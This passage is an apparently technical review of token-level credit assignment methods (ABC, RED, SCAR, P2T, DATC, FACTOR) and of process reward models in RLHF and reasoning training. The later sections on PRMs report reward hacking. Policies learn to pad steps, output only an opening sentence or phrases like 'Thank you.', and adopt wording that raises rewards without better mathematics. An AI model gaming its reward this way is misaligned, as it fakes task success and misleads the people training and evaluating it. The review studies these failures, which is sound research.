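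Cao and colleagues reran the sentiment and dialogue tasks with Chan and colleagues' code, and the order of the two controls reversed in both. On sentiment, uniform credit scored 7.73 and the single end reward 6.86; in dialogue, they scored 6.17 and 6.93. These are rewards on test prompts after training, so they do not directly contradict the earlier averages, but they make the 86% seem less reliable. For summarisation, Cao and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results and switched to another implementation, where the two controls were close, with uniform credit at 1.68 and the single end reward at 1.60.

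### What the preference judge could not separate

A higher reward does not prove that an answer is better, so Chan and colleagues also compared dialogue responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses. The model picked the ABC policy's response over the ordinary RLHF policy's 69.32% of the time (± 1.62 points).

This comparison didn't include a policy trained with uniform credit. Since uniform credit produced most of the reward gain on this task, such a policy might have won most of these comparisons too. Chan and colleagues' explanation is also more about how dense the rewards are than where they are placed. They say dense rewards made the value model's predictions more accurate, which should improve PPO's updates. Judging two whole responses against each other also doesn't show whether the winner had fewer errors, a clearer layout or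 more words.

Later figures suggest that ABC has a smaller advantage over ordinary RLHF. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Cao and colleagues' Shapley-trained dialogue policy won 56.3% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and 54.9% of comparisons with ABC. If the preference formula used for reward models also describes this judge, these rates imply that ABC would beat ordinary RLHF only about 51% of the time. The same calculation for their summaries also gives about 51%. These estimates are indirect, and each win rate comes from about 1,000 comparisons, but both are far below the earlier 69%.

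Chan and colleagues also caution that ABC could make the policy overfit a flawed reward model, because it optimises the score more effectively. They found no more over-optimisation than with ordinary RLHF but say they did not explore the question fully. In their sentiment runs, ABC reached a higher reward at almost every distance from the starting model. This is useful evidence that ABC trains efficiently, but the reward comes from the same model that might be flawed.

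### Whether attention explains the score

Researchers disagreed about whether attention explains a model's predictions before ABC was introduced. Some early studies of transformers found heads that track linguistic relations, such as which noun a pronoun refers to, and treated attention as evidence of how the model reasons. Jain and Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that one can often change the weights a great deal without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, review this literature and call the question unsettled. Their training method uses attention without assuming that it is an explanation.

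ABC depends on the narrower claim that a token's weight measures how far the token moved the score. The attention formula gives two reasons to doubt this. First, a large weight contributes nothing if the vector v_i it multiplies has no bearing on the score. Second, by the last layer, the vector at a given position also carries information from earlier words, so the weight on it is partly a weight on those words.

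In an example from Cao and colleagues, the policy continues a film review that calls some scenes disturbing and the story "powerful and moving". ABC puts a large part of the reward on the final full stop and almost none on the earlier words that decide the sentiment. The reward model may well combine the meaning of the sentence at the full stop, but changing the punctuation would not make the review negative. This is a single example from researchers with a rival method. Such a split may do little harm, because if most of the reward sits on the last full stop, every earlier token has a return close to the full score, and training is close to ordinary RLHF.

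### Later tests of attention-based credit

Huang and colleagues applied attention weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses relative to the starting model. Plain DPO weights every token equally, so it acts as a uniform-credit control. Huang and colleagues asked the starting model which of two responses was better and measured the last-layer attention from its one-letter answer to each response token. They repeated this with the responses swapped and used each token's average attention as its weight.

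They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned only on example dialogues ("SFT") and the other Meta's finished assistant ("Instruct"). GPT-4o mini judged the results:

| Benchmark | SFT, plain DPO | SFT, attention | Instruct, plain DPO | Instruct, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 22.88 | 21.55 | 49.02 | 60.77 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 17.70 | 20.23 | 44.72 | 58.29 |
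| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 7.19 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 38.54 | 49.72 | 53.98 | 52.06 |

Attention weighting did better than plain DPO in five of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The settings for plain DPO came from earlier work, so the weights may not be the only difference between the two.

The tokens with the highest weights included "Yes", "No" and "doesn" (the start of "doesn't"), which can decide whether an answer is right. But in the Instruct data the top token was "(Note", which probably opens a caveat. Its average weight was 0.127 in chosen responses and 0.128 in rejected ones. If the weight were split equally among the tokens of a response of average length, each would get about 0.003.

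Huang and colleagues also tried attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers. Earlier research had found that combined weights match known token importance better than raw attention does, yet rollout did worse on all four benchmarks. So a more faithful measure of importance is not necessarily a better training weight, and good benchmark scores are weak evidence that the weights are faithful.

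Reasoning tasks with checkable answers allow a cleaner test because no reward model is involved. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO and gave selected tokens 1.5 times the usual weight. Their method, FlowTracer, links tokens using the policy's own attention, keeps the routes that lead to the final answer, and selects the 40% of tokens with the most traffic. For the 4-billion-parameter model with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, average accuracy was 37.1% with GRPO alone, 37.2% with extra weight on random tokens, 38.6% with extra weight on tokens chosen by plain attention, and 39.4% with FlowTracer. Weighting random tokens made almost no difference, so placement mattered here. But for the 8-billion-parameter model with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, plain attention and random tokens tied at 50.9%.

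Much of FlowTracer's gain came from tokens that look like formatting. When Dong and colleagues restricted the extra weight to structural delimiters such as punctuation and line breaks, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 38.8%, compared with 37.6% when they restricted it to words with semantic content. In a separate experiment that helps explain this, they cut solutions to school-level problems at a random point, hid 20% of the earlier tokens from the model and let it continue. Hiding high-traffic tokens changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-traffic ones. In these models, a line break can carry the result of the step before it, so credit on a line break isn't necessarily misplaced, but it doesn't identify which step was wrong. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for the final answer alone cannot always separate useful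 intermediate reasoning from reasoning that supports a wrong answer.

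## Prefix scores, Shapley values and gradients as credit

An attention weight shows how much the reward model reads from a position, but not how the score would change if the text there were different. Four later methods measure or estimate such changes, and they differ mainly in what they compare each token with. RED, by Li and colleagues, compares the text up to a token with the text before it. SCAR, by Cao and colleagues, replaces a word, phrase or sentence with blank spaces. Process-to-Token (P2T), by Wu and colleagues, swaps in an uninformative "null" token. Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), by Hu and colleagues, compares the token with others the policy could have picked.

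An invented reward model shows why the comparison matters. Cut the Berlin Wall response down to three parts: the header, the clause "The Berlin Wall fell in November", and the year. The prompt alone scores 0, and a missing part has the same effect whether it leaves a blank or nothing at all:

| Parts present | Score with 1987 | Score with 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clause | 0.2 | 0.2 |
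| Year | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Header and clause | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Header and year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clause and year | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| All three | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The full response scores 0.6 with the wrong year, 1987, and 1.2 with the correct year, 1989, so the mistake lowers the score by 0.6. But the response scores 0.2 higher with 1987 than with no year, perhaps because the year makes the sentence look finished. A method that compares 1987 with no year can therefore correctly report that the wrong year raised the score, even though the reward model scores the correct year higher.

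### RED and unfinished text

RED gives each token the prefix-score difference from the section on policy gradients, S_t − S_(t−1), which is the change in score when the token is added. This takes only one pass through the reward model, because the model already computes an internal state at every position. Li and colleagues apply the final scoring layer to all of these states instead of only the last.

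RED gives the header, the clause and the year +0.2 each when the response says 1987, but gives the year +0.8 when it says 1989. The mistake therefore lowers the year's reward, but this is visible only when the two responses are compared. Within the response that says 1987, the wrong year gets the same reward as the header.

Scores for unfinished text can be very inaccurate. Suppose the score drops from 0.4 to −0.5 when the text breaks off after "fell in", and returns to 0.4 after "November". RED gives "in" −0.9 and "November" +0.9, although neither word changed the final score. Such errors cancel on average under full, undiscounted returns, but not if each reward affects only its own token.

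Even accurate prefix scores could drop later than the error. Suppose the response goes on to say that Germany reunified eleven months later, in October 1990. That is true, but it contradicts the earlier date of November 1987. A reward model that notices only the contradiction will lower its score at "1990", and RED will assign the drop to a correct date.

The evidence for RED is mostly results after training. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, and with all three models RED had the highest average reward, the best win rate by reward and the best rating from GPT-4. The gains were smaller when they replaced PPO with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. None of these measures uses responses with marked errors, and the Mickey Mouse example, where "Yes" gets the most credit, has no error in it. Li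 and colleagues also argue that a redistribution need not be optimal to help training. If that is right, better training results are weak evidence that RED credited the right tokens.

### SCAR and deleted text

SCAR borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The players here are N units of text. With v(S) as the score of a version that contains only the units in S, the credit of unit u is

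credit(u) = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with u) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other units. The same value results from adding the units one at a time in a random order, recording how much the score changes when u is added, and averaging over all orders.

In the example, 1987 contributes nothing if it is added before the clause and 0.2 if it is added after, so its credit is the average, 0.1. The clause gets 0.3 and the header 0.2. With the correct year, 1989, the year gets 0.4, the clause 0.6 and the header still 0.2. The mistake therefore lowers the credit of the year and the clause by 0.3 each. As in the earlier header example, half of a joint effect goes to the other unit involved, which here is a true clause.

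Cao and colleagues write that, ideally, the policy would fill the gap left by each missing unit many times and v would be the average score. In practice they fill the gaps with empty spaces, so the reward model scores responses that are even less like its training data than RED's unfinished responses. In the formula, the comparison that removes u from an otherwise intact response has a weight of only 1/N. With ten sentences, the other 90% of the weight goes to comparisons in which at least one other sentence is already missing.

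Cao and colleagues also set the score of the empty response to zero, whatever the reward model would give it. If the true score is −2, each of the N units gets 2/N too little credit. Unlike an offset under attention-based credit, this shifts all units equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

The number of combinations doubles with every unit, so Cao and colleagues limit the number of units. They use single tokens for very short responses, phrases from a grammatical parse for medium ones and whole sentences for long ones. They also approximate the Shapley value by the Owen value, which sorts the units into groups and, when scoring a unit, adds or removes the other groups only as blocks. Each unit's credit goes to its last token. In a long answer about the Berlin Wall, the sentence containing 1987 therefore gets a single reward at its full stop, which could show that the sentence is bad but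 not which word is responsible.

Cao and colleagues report that their method converged faster and reached higher final rewards than ordinary RLHF and attention-based credit on three tasks. We can't tell from those rewards, or from the win rates in the previous section, whether a low-credit sentence contained a mistake. They also cite Mohammadi, who used Shapley values to show that words with little information have an outsized effect on language models' decisions. If a reward model behaves this way, exact Shapley values will assign the credit to those words.

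### P2T and the null token

P2T works on the separate steps of a mathematical solution, each of which has a score from a process reward model (PRM). A token's influence is the drop in the step's score when a null token takes its place:

I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_i replaced by e_null) ≈ ∇R · (e_i − e_null)

E is the list of embeddings, the input vectors that represent the tokens, and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to e_i. The exact version needs another pass through the PRM for every token, while the approximation on the right needs only one forward and one backward pass for all of them.

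Wu and colleagues then discard the sign of the influence and use its size to adjust the step's reward R_s:

reward of token i = R_s × (1 + η × |I_i| / Σ_j |I_j|)

They set η to 0.5 and add the result to GRPO's advantage. The adjustment is small, since a token with a tenth of the total influence in its step gets 5% more than R_s.

The exact influences in the example are 0.2 for the header, 0.4 for the clause and 0.2 for 1987. If every score were 1 lower, these influences would be the same, but the response would score −0.4, and P2T would give −0.50 to the clause and −0.45 each to the header and 1987. The true clause would get the largest penalty because removing it lowers the score the most. A token with a large influence therefore isn't necessarily the cause of a bad score, even if the influence is estimated perfectly.

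The estimate can also be poor because a gradient describes very small changes, and swapping one token for another is not a small change. Suppose the score rises as an embedding moves away from the null token, then levels off before the embedding reaches the actual token. The gradient at the actual token is zero, so the estimated influence is zero, although replacing the actual token with the null token would remove the whole gain.

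The choice of null token matters as well. Wu and colleagues tried four, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Null token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| All zeros | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn marker | 50.3 |

Step scores with no adjustment for tokens gave 50.6%, so the wrong null token removed the gain. Wu and colleagues explain that the end-of-turn marker marks a response as complete, which affects the PRM's score. The zero and average vectors have no such meaning, but the PRM has never received them as inputs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment ranks null tokens by the trained policy's accuracy and doesn't check whether the estimated influences match the real changes in score.

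The two versions of the paper also differ in method. In the conference version, Wu and colleagues weight tokens by exp(I_i) instead of |I_i|. In a step with a negative score, this penalises the token that raised the score most, rather than the token responsible for the low score, most heavily. The same version says that the token rewards add up to the original reward, but every token gets at least the full R, so they add up to more than N times as much. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the conference version multiplies the token rewards by 0.1 and the revised version by 1.0, yet both report the same accuracies.

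The paper's two versions give different accounts of the signed-credit test described in the previous section. The revised version reports 52.6% accuracy with signed weights and 53.8% with unsigned ones. The conference version gives the same two numbers for a comparison between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient at several points between the null token and the actual one. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence about whether signs help.

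P2T beat plain GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark that Wu and colleagues tried. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.0% with the final-answer reward alone, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% when those scores were adjusted for each token. These problems have checkable answers, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the gains. The step-score run gives every token in a step the same credit, so it serves as a control for the token-level adjustment. However, Wu and colleagues include no shuffled control and report no spread across training runs. Neither version of the paper tests P2T on solutions with marked errors.

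### DATC and the policy's alternatives

DATC comes closer to estimating what would have happened if the policy had written 1989, which none of the comparisons so far does. It starts from the update that GRPO is about to make and estimates how much the update at each position would raise the reward model's score.

Reinforcing a token raises its logit and lowers the logits of the other candidates. If p_t(b) is the policy's probability for candidate b, this direction k_t has the entry 1 − p_t for the chosen token and −p_t(b) for every other one. Hu and colleagues also compute g_t, the direction in which the logits would have to move to raise the reward. They pass the reward model's gradient back to its input embeddings and from there to the policy's probabilities. The credit is the product of the two directions:

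d_t = g_t · k_t = (1/σ) × [ p_t(a_t) C_t(a_t) − Σ_b p_t(b)² C_t(b) ]

The chosen token is a_t, and σ is the scale that GRPO uses to standardise rewards. C_t(b) is the estimated score with candidate b in this position, minus the average over all candidates, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A response of T tokens with advantage A then gets the token weights

w_t = T × softmax(A × d_t / τ)

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, so the weights average 1. The temperature τ keeps each weight between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments.

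Suppose the policy gives 1987 and 1989 a probability of 50% each, the estimates are exact and σ is 1. The average score is 0.9, so C is −0.3 for 1987 and +0.3 for 1989, and the credit d is −0.15 and +0.15 respectively. In a losing response, 1987 gets extra weight, so training pushes its probability down more strongly. In a winning response, it gets less weight, but training still reinforces it weakly. This is the first of the four methods to give the wrong year a negative value.

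That value depends on p, the probability the policy assigns to 1987. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to −2p(1 − p)² × 0.6. At p = 0.99 the credit is about −0.0001, over 1,200 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so the year looks neutral. This makes sense for an update rule, because one step can hardly change such a confident choice, but it also means that DATC will tend to give almost no credit to the errors the policy is most confident in.

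DATC also uses a linear approximation, predicting the score for 1989 from the gradient at 1987 with every later token held fixed. It also assumes that training can move the logits at different positions independently, although they share parameters. Hu and colleagues checked this assumption on 100 batches. DATC's predicted advantage over GRPO correlated at 0.59 with the advantage they calculated from an actual parameter update. But both calculations use the same approximate gradient, so the check doesn't test whether the reward model's score would change as predicted.

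### The comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base

Hu and colleagues compared three of the four methods directly. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base some light supervised fine-tuning ("SFT"), then trained it with a Skywork reward model on 2,000 prompts, with 8 responses to each. GPT-4.1 judged the policy's responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval and those of GPT-4o mini on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o scored the responses on MT-Bench. λ is the largest weight a token can have.

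| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.65 | 8.42 | 6.76 | −2.54 |
| SFT only | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 3.75 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 | 10.87 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 | 6.14 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 | 10.96 |
| DATC, λ = 2 | 41.49 | 34.49 | 7.77 | 12.89 |
| DATC, λ = 4 | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 | 13.35 |
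| DATC, λ = 8 | 45.96 | 37.63 | 7.98 | 12.91 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 | 10.73 |
| DATC without direction | 1.53 | 1.23 | 2.71 | −4.02 |

The row for λ = 4, the main setting, averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.12 points on AlpacaEval and 1.79 on Arena-Hard. Its leads over GRPO, about 12 and 11 points respectively, are far larger. The paper gives no spread for the other methods in this table.

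P2T did about as well as plain GRPO, and RED did much worse. Neither method was tested in its original setting. P2T normally splits the scores of reasoning steps, but here it had to split one score for a whole response. Li and colleagues paired RED with PPO and RLOO rather than GRPO. Hu and colleagues used the same optimisation settings for every method but do not explain how they turned RED's rewards into GRPO advantages. If each change in prefix score affected only its own token, errors in those scores would no longer cancel, which might account for the poor result.

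The version without direction replaces d_t with the product of the two vectors' sizes, and it did worse than the untrained model. This is weaker evidence against P2T's use of size alone than it appears, because the two methods use size differently. Hu and colleagues still multiply the size by A, so in a losing response the tokens with the smallest values are suppressed most. P2T gives extra weight to influential tokens in both good and bad steps.

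In the shuffled version, Hu and colleagues computed DATC's weights as usual and then assigned them to random positions in the same response, which left their average and maximum unchanged. The AlpacaEval win rate fell by 16.95 points, to below GRPO's. DATC's gain therefore depends on which tokens get the large weights, not just on the weights being unequal.

But the useful positions may not be the ones with mistakes. DATC's gradients come from the reward model, so they point to wherever an update would raise that model's score. With the earlier reward model, whose score rises with headers and does not depend on dates, DATC would put its large weights on the header tokens, and shuffling would scatter them. The policy would then learn to produce headers more slowly, so its reward would fall, and so would its win rate if the judge also favoured headers. The table would look much the same even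 if DATC never put any weight on a wrong date.

Length is unlikely to explain the result. AlpacaEval's raw win rate doesn't adjust for response length, but at the end of training DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's for both base models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Base they averaged 498 tokens, compared with 605. They were longer only for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where DATC gained 0.86 points on AlpacaEval, within one standard deviation. The paper doesn't report how often the policies used headers, bold text or hedges.

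DATC's one safeguard against credit for layout is a fixed weight of 1 for blank space, end markers and full stops attached to line breaks. Bold markers and words such as "however" can still get up to four times the normal weight.

People also preferred DATC's responses. Seven evaluators saw four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts and voted for the best, considering correctness, clarity and completeness. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4. This makes it less likely that DATC merely exploited quirks of the reward model or of GPT-4.1. But each vote was for a whole response, so the votes can't show which tokens received credit.

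The only direct evidence of where the weights fall is a figure with excerpts from four training responses. One losing response guesses the search engine Google from clues that don't support it, and "Google" has a high weight. Another describes the Amazon's rainfall as "Tap water", and the high weight is on "water", although "Tap" is the wrong word. In a winning response, which corrects "the Greek Empire, or more accurately, Ancient Greece", the high weight is on "accurately". Reinforcing that word teaches the policy to announce a correction, but not necessarily to make one. Four chosen excerpts can't show how often any of this happens, and Hu and colleagues have no set of labelled errors.

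### A shuffle with tasks that can be checked

In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar shuffle without a reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to do household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), buy products on a simulated website (WebShop) and run simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). The environment determines whether the agent has succeeded, so the agent gets no reward for style.

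The FACTOR method first divides the credit for an episode among the agent's actions, then divides each action's credit among its tokens using a frozen copy of the policy that is also given what happened after the action. Tokens to which this copy assigns a higher probability than the policy did get more of the credit for a good action, and tokens to which it assigns a lower probability get more of the blame for a bad one. The token weights average 1 within each action and are active only in steps 11 to 49 of 150.

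The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.0 ± 0.5 | 82.4 ± 0.6 | 48.9 ± 0.8 |
| Equal weights within each action | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.8 | 46.8 ± 0.7 |
| Token weights shuffled | 90.3 ± 1.3 | 80.7 ± 1.2 | 45.6 ± 1.3 |
| Action credits shuffled | 90.8 ± 1.0 | 82.5 ± 0.8 | 44.9 ± 1.0 |

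Shuffling the token weights lowered scores by 1.7 points on ALFWorld, 1.7 on WebShop and 3.3 on ScienceWorld. These drops alone don't show that the original placement helped, because random weights can do harm. On ALFWorld, equal weights did as well as the full method, so the whole drop came from that harm. The same harm accounts for part of DATC's 16.95-point lead over its shuffled version. Random weights scored 4.77 points below plain GRPO, which weights tokens equally, so DATC's placement gained the other 12.18.

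Ma and colleagues also tested the placement of the weights by changing the text. They took 500 good and 500 bad actions from ALFWorld and replaced either the quarter of tokens with the highest weights or the quarter with the lowest. Each replacement was a random word of the same part of speech and similar frequency, and the agent then continued from the changed action. In good actions, replacing the high-weight tokens lowered the return by 13.7 percentage points more than replacing the low-weight ones. In bad actions, it raised the return by 7.9 points more. The gaps shrank to 10.2 and 6.1 points when Ma and colleagues compared only tokens that were equally probable under the policy.

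The result for bad actions comes closest to evidence that credit identifies mistakes, because changing the most heavily blamed words led to better outcomes. But the link is weak. A classifier using the change in return after a replacement scored only 0.60 at telling high-weight from low-weight tokens in bad actions, where 0.5 is chance. Ma and colleagues add that verbs and object names tend to have high weights and also to matter most for the outcome. In a command such as "go to shelf", changing the object may improve a bad action only because it sends the agent somewhere else.

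## Process reward models that pay for style and length

Most of the methods so far start with one score for a whole response and then work out which tokens were responsible for it. A process reward model (PRM), like the one used in P2T, scores each step of a solution, so a wrong step can get a low score directly. However, a PRM is also a trained model, and its scores can depend on the wording or length of a step. The training algorithm then has to combine the step scores, and the policy can exploit each of the common ways of doing this.

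### How a PRM scores a step

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe several designs. A discriminative PRM reads the problem x and the solution up to step t, and outputs

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t))

Here s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the network's raw output, and σ is the function from the preference formula, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A generative PRM writes a critique of the step and then judges it. Its score is often the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no".

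A score's meaning depends on the training labels. For the PRM800K dataset, people judged the correctness of about 800,000 steps. The Math-Shepherd dataset instead labels a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. A true remark should score high for correctness even if it doesn't make the right answer more likely.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) combines step scores into one number differently for each PRM. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so the paper uses the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is designed to find the first error, so the paper uses the lowest score, since one wrong step can spoil a solution. In reinforcement learning, it is more common to add up the step scores.

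These invented scores show how much the choice matters for a PRM that judges correctness:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Solution with a mistake | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| Same mistake, plus six steps of restatement | as above, then six at 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| Opening sentence only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

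When the step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as high as the correct one. Padding doesn't change the minimum step reward, but an opening sentence with nothing after it scores highest on both the minimum and the mean.

### Adding up step scores

Step scores with no fixed total can change which policy is best. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a real training response, scored by a PRM that gives wrong steps negative scores. The response opens with three steps of thinking aloud, which score 2.71 in total. The six solution steps that follow, several of them wrong, total −0.17. The policy would have received more reward by stopping before it tried to solve the problem. The first solution step scores 0.90, but its return is −0.17 because of the mistakes after it, so training makes even this step less likely.

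The PRM's scores in this example are reasonable, since the wrong steps are the ones with negative scores. But step scores that locate errors can still reinforce the wrong behaviour if the algorithm adds them up. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

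In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked for the same incentive in existing data. The VersaPRM dataset has about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. Each line of reasoning is labelled +1 or −1, and each final answer is labelled right or wrong. Forbes and colleagues scored each response by adding up its line labels, plus 1 if the final answer was right. Under this rule, a wrong response with eight good lines and one bad line earns 7, while a right response with four good lines earns 5.

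They then checked which responses had the highest total for their question. The table gives percentages of all responses:

| Step rewards | Right, highest total | Right, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels added up | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| DELTA, an earlier correction | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Labels minus their mean | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

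The 44.8% is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because a right response can lose to another right response with more good lines. That shows an incentive to write more but not to be wrong. The worrying cases are the 3.2%, or about 2,700 responses, where a wrong answer ranked first. The table doesn't separate out questions that no response answered correctly, so some of these cases may come from such questions. Forbes and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their study shows the incentive exists but not that a policy would follow it.

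Their simplest correction subtracts the response's mean label from each label:

F′_t = F_t − (mean of F over the response)

The corrected labels always add up to zero, so only the point for a right answer affects a response's total. In the nine-line wrong response, each good line gets +0.22 and the bad line gets −1.78. In the right response, every line gets zero, so its total is 1, compared with 0 for the wrong response. Another correction, ADOPS, adjusts the step rewards just enough to stop wrong responses from scoring highest, and gives the same percentages.

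This protects the best policy, but the mean depends on the later lines, so the warning about PPO dropping past rewards applies here too. If the bad line comes first, the next line's return is +1.78, while every line in the correct response has a return of 1.

### Averages and step counts

Averaging the scores weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward that includes the share of correct steps:

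reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if a generative PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with three correct steps out of five earns 0.24, and adding fifteen trivially correct steps raises this to 0.36. The weights keep such padding from lifting a rejected solution above an accepted one, since a rejected solution earns at most 0.4 and an accepted one at least 0.6. Using the mean step score alone is riskier. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, trained a policy on medical questions with that reward, which rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell.

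Another formula that Rahman and colleagues tested gives each correct step 1/K, where K is the number of steps in its solution, so a solution with no wrong steps always totals 1. But the formula then subtracts the average over all steps in the group, divides by the standard deviation, and adds up the results. Suppose a group has two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The average step reward is 2/11, or about 0.18. The single step is 0.82 above it, while the ten steps are each 0.08 below it, or 0.82 below in total. After scaling, and with the paper's weight of 0.2 for this term, the short solution gets +0.63 and the first step of the long one gets −0.63. Training would thus favour putting everything in one step.

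Cheng and colleagues saw this happen with a related formula that subtracted the average step reward of the other responses. Their policy ended up writing one extremely long step, which gives the PRM no separate steps to check.

PRM rewards can also work well. Rahman and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it using only the verdict of a PRM that explains its judgement of each step. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy they trained by checking final answers.

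### Taking the minimum

Padding can't raise the minimum step score, which rises only when the weakest step improves, but every additional step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 90% chance of passing, a one-step solution passes 90% of the time and a ten-step solution only 35% of the time. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim is less likely to score low than one that does.

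Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. They used the minimum score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no errors for a PRM to penalise.

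Cheng and colleagues also use the minimum score to decide how much credit each step gets. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice they use a smooth version of this rule. In the response with three thinking steps, it gives all nine steps a negative return, and the lowest, −0.32, is on the first wrong step. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, slightly above the 48.3% it reached with rewards from checking final answers.

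But 49.3% comes from the best checkpoint saved during training. Later, at step 270, the same approach broke down and the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless sentence can't reflect the missing solution after it. They saw this breakdown in every run that relied on the PRM alone. When they also checked the final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%.

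Fan and colleagues prevented the collapse without using correct answers. They gave a response zero reward if they couldn't extract a final answer from it, and otherwise used its lowest step score. Training on the questions from four medical test sets raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 74.0%. The zero-reward rule blocks the empty opening sentence but still allows one safe sentence followed by a guess. The higher accuracy suggests that the policy did not learn to do that. Fan and colleagues also started with a policy that got most questions right, so there was plenty of good reasoning to reinforce, whereas the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained could solve almost none of its problems.

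### The Skywork run and the rephrasing test

A PRM that estimates the chance of success should give an empty opening sentence a low score on a hard problem. In their second run, Tiwari and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score for the last step as the reward, and the policy didn't collapse into silence. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed near zero and peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed.

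The run shows that the reward can rise by about 0.7 with almost no gain in accuracy. Because the policy started out so weak, we can't tell whether this PRM would damage a policy that could already solve the problems.

To find out how much of the gain came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, keeping the mathematical content the same, and scored them again:

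| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain (43%). If the PRM had responded only to the mathematics, the score would have stayed at 0.641. This is good evidence that the policy learned some wording that the PRM rewarded, though it doesn't show which words.

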